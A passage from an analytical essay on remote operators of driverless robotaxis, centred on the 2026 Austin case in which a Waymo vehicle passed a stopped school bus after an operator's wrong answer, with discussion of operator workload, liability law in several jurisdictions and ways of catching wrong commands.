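These figures are upper limits on the number of requests the operators handled, assuming they were busy no more than half the time. The actual number may have been far lower, since a company that expects sudden peaks may keep many operators idle on a normal afternoon. If operators were busy only 5 percent of the time and each request took 30 seconds, the vehicles would send one request every 57 miles.

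The table also averages over the whole week. Demand for taxis is higher on a Friday evening than at four in the morning, so a team that is half busy on average could be close to its limit at peak times, unless the company changes the number of people on duty. Waymo's figure of "approximately 70" on duty at any given time suggests that this number changes little, though the company could schedule other work for quiet hours.

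The number of operators also depends on where they may work. About half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios. If a law barred the overseas staff from helping any of Waymo's vehicles and Waymo did not replace them, each remaining operator would have about twice as many requests to handle. A team that had been busy half the time would then be busy all the time.

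The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public needs to know how often vehicles get help to judge how autonomous they are. To judge whether a company has enough operators, the public would also need to know how long operators take to handle each request, and both figures would have to cover the busiest hours. A company that preferred to keep those figures private could instead publish how long its vehicles waited for an answer in the worst hour of each month. For Waymo in December 2025, that hour was probably after 5 pm on the 20th, and the public would learn much more from the wait in that hour than from an average of 43 vehicles per operator.

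## What happens when the command is wrong

On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus that was picking up children, after a remote operator gave the vehicle a wrong answer. The main account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

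### One wrong word in Austin

At about 7:55 am, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing, and the two stop arms on the driver's side were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

A Waymo vehicle with nobody on board was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent a remote operator the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

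One wrong word from the operator was enough to send the vehicle past the bus, and the vehicle did not override it. The operator was in the United States, so a slow link to an overseas centre does not explain the mistake. An outdated picture is also unlikely to be the cause, since the bus was apparently showing the same signals when the vehicle stopped for it as when it drove past.

Other explanations are possible. The three cars in the lane beside the bus drove between it and the Waymo vehicle's cameras and may have blocked the view. A bus that everyone drives past can also look as if it isn't loading. Strobing lights may appear dark in a single video frame. Waymo has been testing its vehicles with the district's buses to learn more about their lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That headline is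 premature, because NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

Faulty software had already caused Waymo's vehicles to pass school buses. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), the fault followed a software release in August 2025. Some vehicles that had stopped for a bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault. By November 17 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. The January case came after this fix and had a different immediate trigger.

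NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. NTSB has added a March 25 case to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

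These reports do not show how many of the incidents after the update involved an operator's answer. NHTSA's query could answer this, since the agency intends to determine what caused them. If most were software errors, better operators would prevent few of them.

### Other mistakes by operators

In an earlier Waymo case, in San Francisco in January 2024, a vehicle drove through a red light after an operator gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell. As in Austin, the operator's mistake concerned a signal.

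Mistakes in remote driving tend to involve objects. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which Tesla's operators were driving the car themselves:

- In July 2025, an operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, an operator hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, an operator who was getting a car out of a dead end hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

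A vehicle carrying out a discrete command would have had a good chance of detecting the fence and the barricade with its own sensors. It would have been less likely to detect the stump, because it was hidden on a grassy slope. These crashes support the argument that the vehicle should steer even when a person decides where it goes.

Tesla's crash reports do not show how often remote drivers make mistakes. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but the reports cover only collisions. Tesla has not disclosed how many times its operators moved a car without hitting anything.

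The public record also covers the two kinds of mistake unequally. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so there is a record when a remote driver hits a fence, but there may be none when a wrong command breaks a traffic rule without causing a crash. Koopman points out that the school bus reports came mainly from Austin because the district's buses carry enforcement cameras. Without them, the wrong answer of January 12 might never have become public.

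### What the companies promised

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office. The office argued that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances.

Five weeks after its vehicle accepted the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo wrote only that its driving system "can" reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". This is consistent with what happened, since a vehicle that can reject advice may still fail to do so. Zoox makes a stronger promise, that its vehicles will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. That promise is harder to keep, because a vehicle can notice such a conflict only if it has perceived reality correctly.

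A vehicle can fairly easily refuse a command to drive on when a wall is in its way, because none of the steps involved depends on what the operator says. Lidar measures the distance to the wall, software calculates that the planned path would hit it, and the vehicle stays where it is.

At the bus, the vehicle could not check the answer because its software had not determined whether the signals were active, which is why it sent the prompt. Once it accepted "No", the rule about school buses no longer seemed to apply. The lane ahead was clear, so a final check for collisions would have found nothing wrong.

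In its recall filing, Waymo stressed that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while its vehicles drove past stopped buses. These help protect a child who is already in view, but traffic has to stop for a school bus partly because a child may step out from in front of it. A car travelling at 20 mph needs about 8 metres to stop, even if it starts braking within 0.3 seconds, so it cannot stop in time if a child appears 5 metres ahead. Claims Journal reported that in one of the Austin incidents, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

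A vehicle does not have to discard its own estimate when an operator answers. Suppose its software puts the probability that the signals are active at *p*, and operators give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

p × e ÷ (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e)).

The table assumes that operators are wrong once in 100 answers.

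| Vehicle's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

If the vehicle estimates a 50 percent chance that the signals are active, the operator's "No" should lower that to about 1 percent, which may still be too high when children could be crossing. If its estimate is already 99 percent, a "No" leaves an even chance, and driving on would be reckless. NTSB's preliminary account does not give the vehicle's estimate. The final report could include it, which would help show whether the vehicle should have refused the command.

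### When an operator should be able to overrule the vehicle

Tener and Lanir propose that an operator may override a traffic rule or a false obstacle but not a physical hazard. This works well when everyone knows which of these has stopped the vehicle.

If the operator is wrong to let the taxi cross the solid lane line at the fallen tree, the vehicle still watches for oncoming traffic. However, road engineers often paint a solid line before the brow of a hill because drivers cannot see what is coming, and the vehicle's sensors cannot detect it either. Permission to cross the line there would remove the only protection against a car on the other side of the hill.

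Tener and Lanir would let the operator override the vehicle's "safety envelope", the limits that keep it clear of obstacles. But an operator who mistakes a dark piece of tyre for a shadow would use the same override as one who correctly identifies a shadow. The vehicle could reduce this risk by applying the override only to the spot the operator marked, then creeping forward while its lidar measures whether anything rises above the road. If something does, the vehicle should stop despite the override.

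An operator should not be able to send a vehicle into deep water, but cameras and lidar mostly detect the water's surface and reveal little about its depth. In the Swedish truck experiment, when the sensors could not confirm that a puddle was safe, the planned solution was for the operator to drive the truck through it. Banning overrides would leave a truck stranded at a shallow puddle, but allowing them would put the truck in danger if the operator misjudged the depth.

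The proposed rule about what operators may override also helps only if the vehicle stops before entering deep water. Waymo acknowledged in another filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its vehicles might slow down but fail to stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impossible to cross.

Stopping for a school bus's stop arm is a traffic rule, so the proposal, read literally, would let the operator override it. But the rule protects children whom the sensors may not see. By answering "No", the operator in Austin told the vehicle that the rule did not apply, rather than granting an exception to it.

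Some rules therefore need safeguards almost as strong as those against hitting a physical obstacle, because they prevent collisions with people or vehicles that nobody can see yet. These include the rules for stop arms, red lights, railway signals and solid lines at hilltops. A vehicle could require stronger evidence than a single answer from the operator before it passes any of these. It doesn't need that extra evidence to cross a solid line on a straight, open road, because it can check directly whether the other lane is clear.

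Tener and Lanir ask but do not answer whether a vehicle should drive to a point that an operator has marked on the pavement, and who would be liable if a vehicle crossed a solid line on an operator's instructions and then crashed.

### Who is responsible in law

Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic rules, even when nobody is inside. Waymo was therefore responsible for the violation in Austin, whether the software or the person in Michigan made the mistake. This makes enforcement simple, but the public doesn't learn which of them needs to improve.

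California also directs enforcement at the company. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The state's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. Someone who only answers a question during the trip does not fit that definition well.

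The state's new law on remote operations, SB 1246, began with a different concern, where operators work. The June version required them to be in the United States, which could improve their knowledge of American road signs, but the operator who gave the wrong answer in Austin was already in the country.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, divides the duties in more detail. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes one or more manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone.

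German law requires what the American companies promised Markey, but a vehicle still cannot reject a command because of a danger it has not detected. The procedure suits the taxi at the fallen tree, which has determined that its path would cross a solid line. The vehicle in Austin had not determined whether driving on would break a rule, so it might not have started the procedure.

A different form of request could still have helped. A supervisor asked to approve "drive past the stopped school bus" is likely to think about children crossing, while an operator asked whether the signals are active may treat the question as routine picture labelling.

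In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for injuries even if nobody proves fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who can be personally liable for carelessness. An injured person can therefore claim compensation without first finding out whether the supervisor or the software was wrong. In the United States, employers are generally liable for mistakes that employees make at work, but a dispute over a wrong command could still depend on whether the operator was an employee or a contractor, and on whether the vehicle should have refused the command.

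Senator Edward J. Markey's office says that no US federal standards governed remote operations in March 2026 and that he is preparing legislation to impose "strong, enforceable regulations". NTSB can recommend changes to how companies train operators or word their questions, but its recommendations are not binding. Koopman notes that NTSB has rated as unacceptable several of NHTSA's responses to its earlier recommendations on automated vehicles. NHTSA has more power because its investigations can lead to mandatory recalls. A recall can fix software that accepts an unsafe answer, but is less suited to fixing an operator's training.

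Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is the combined safety of the robotaxi and its remote assistant. That is a good basis for regulation, because it leaves a company no reason to argue over whether the vehicle or the assistant failed. A regulator would then need records of wrong commands, including those that didn't lead to a crash, but Markey's question to the companies about past failures covered only crashes.

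### Ways to catch a wrong answer

Training can reduce mistakes but will not eliminate them. Waymo has enough staff to handle 100,000 requests a week. If its operators handled that many and got one in 1,000 wrong, they would make 100 mistakes a week. Most would probably be harmless, such as sending a vehicle on a needless detour. Safeguards should concentrate on the few that could put a vehicle in front of a child or a train.

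One safeguard is to have a second operator answer too. If each operator is wrong once in 100 answers, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. But they would be watching the same video, so their mistakes may not be independent. If half of all mistakes come from something that misleads everyone, such as glare or a car blocking the view, both operators will be wrong about once in 200, and the second operator will only halve the risk. Showing the second operator a recording from a few seconds earlier, or the view from another camera, would make the second answer more independent.

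Getting a second opinion on every request would double much of the operators' work, and could have worsened the backlog in the San Francisco blackout. Second opinions are more practical for stop arms and railway crossings, or when the operator's answer conflicts with the vehicle's estimate. If 5 percent of answers conflicted, checking those would require only about 5 percent more answers from operators.

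A better question might prevent the mistake. Waymo's prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the bus was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The operator could instead choose between "signals on", "signals off", "not a school bus" and "can't tell", or mark the stop arm on the picture. If the operator then chose "not a school bus" for a vehicle that the software had confidently classified as one, the contradiction would be obvious. The "can't tell" option matters because a yes-or-no question encourages people to guess when the picture is unclear.

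Marking evidence takes perhaps a few seconds longer than tapping "No", and it works better for a "yes" than for a "no" because an operator cannot point to the absence of a stop arm. For a "no", the operator could mark where the arm would be and confirm that the arm is visible and folded. If a passing car hides that side of the bus, the operator would notice that the answer has to wait.

The screen could also show the vehicle's own estimate, for example "red lights detected: 80 percent". An operator who saw this would have a reason to look again before answering "No". But operators might start accepting the estimate without checking it, and their answers would then add little. A compromise is to show the estimate only after the operator has answered, and only if it differs from the answer. This keeps the operator's first judgement independent and still prompts a second look.

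Finally, the vehicle could wait unless it has strong evidence that moving is safe. It would then stay still until an operator answered, and keep waiting if the answer did not settle the matter. This causes little delay at a school bus, because the children board and the driver folds in the stop arms, often within a minute, and the vehicle no longer needs an answer.

In other situations, waiting can be harmful, because a vehicle that pauses in a traffic lane to avoid one danger may create another. A stopped Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance during the response to a shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a Level 4 vehicle awaiting help should either keep moving safely or reach a minimal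 risk condition, and has pushed for a stricter minimum standard for that condition.

The default should therefore depend on the question. At a school bus's stop arm, a vehicle should keep waiting until the bus folds the arm in or there is overwhelming evidence that it can go. At a dark traffic signal, it can usually proceed as it would at a four-way stop, because hundreds of vehicles waiting for confirmation could block a city. At a railway crossing, it should wait before the tracks and begin to cross only if there is space for it on the far side.

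Companies could also avoid some of these questions. Koopman suggests using online bus-tracking software to keep robotaxis away from school buses, or putting safety drivers in the robotaxis. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company refused.

Buses can also send their own warnings. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that warns approaching drivers inside their vehicles when a school bus has stopped. If robotaxis received such a signal, they would have evidence that did not depend on the cameras or the operator, and could reject a wrong "No" at a bus that carries the equipment. Other buses would send no signal, so a vehicle must not treat the lack of one as evidence that the road is safe.
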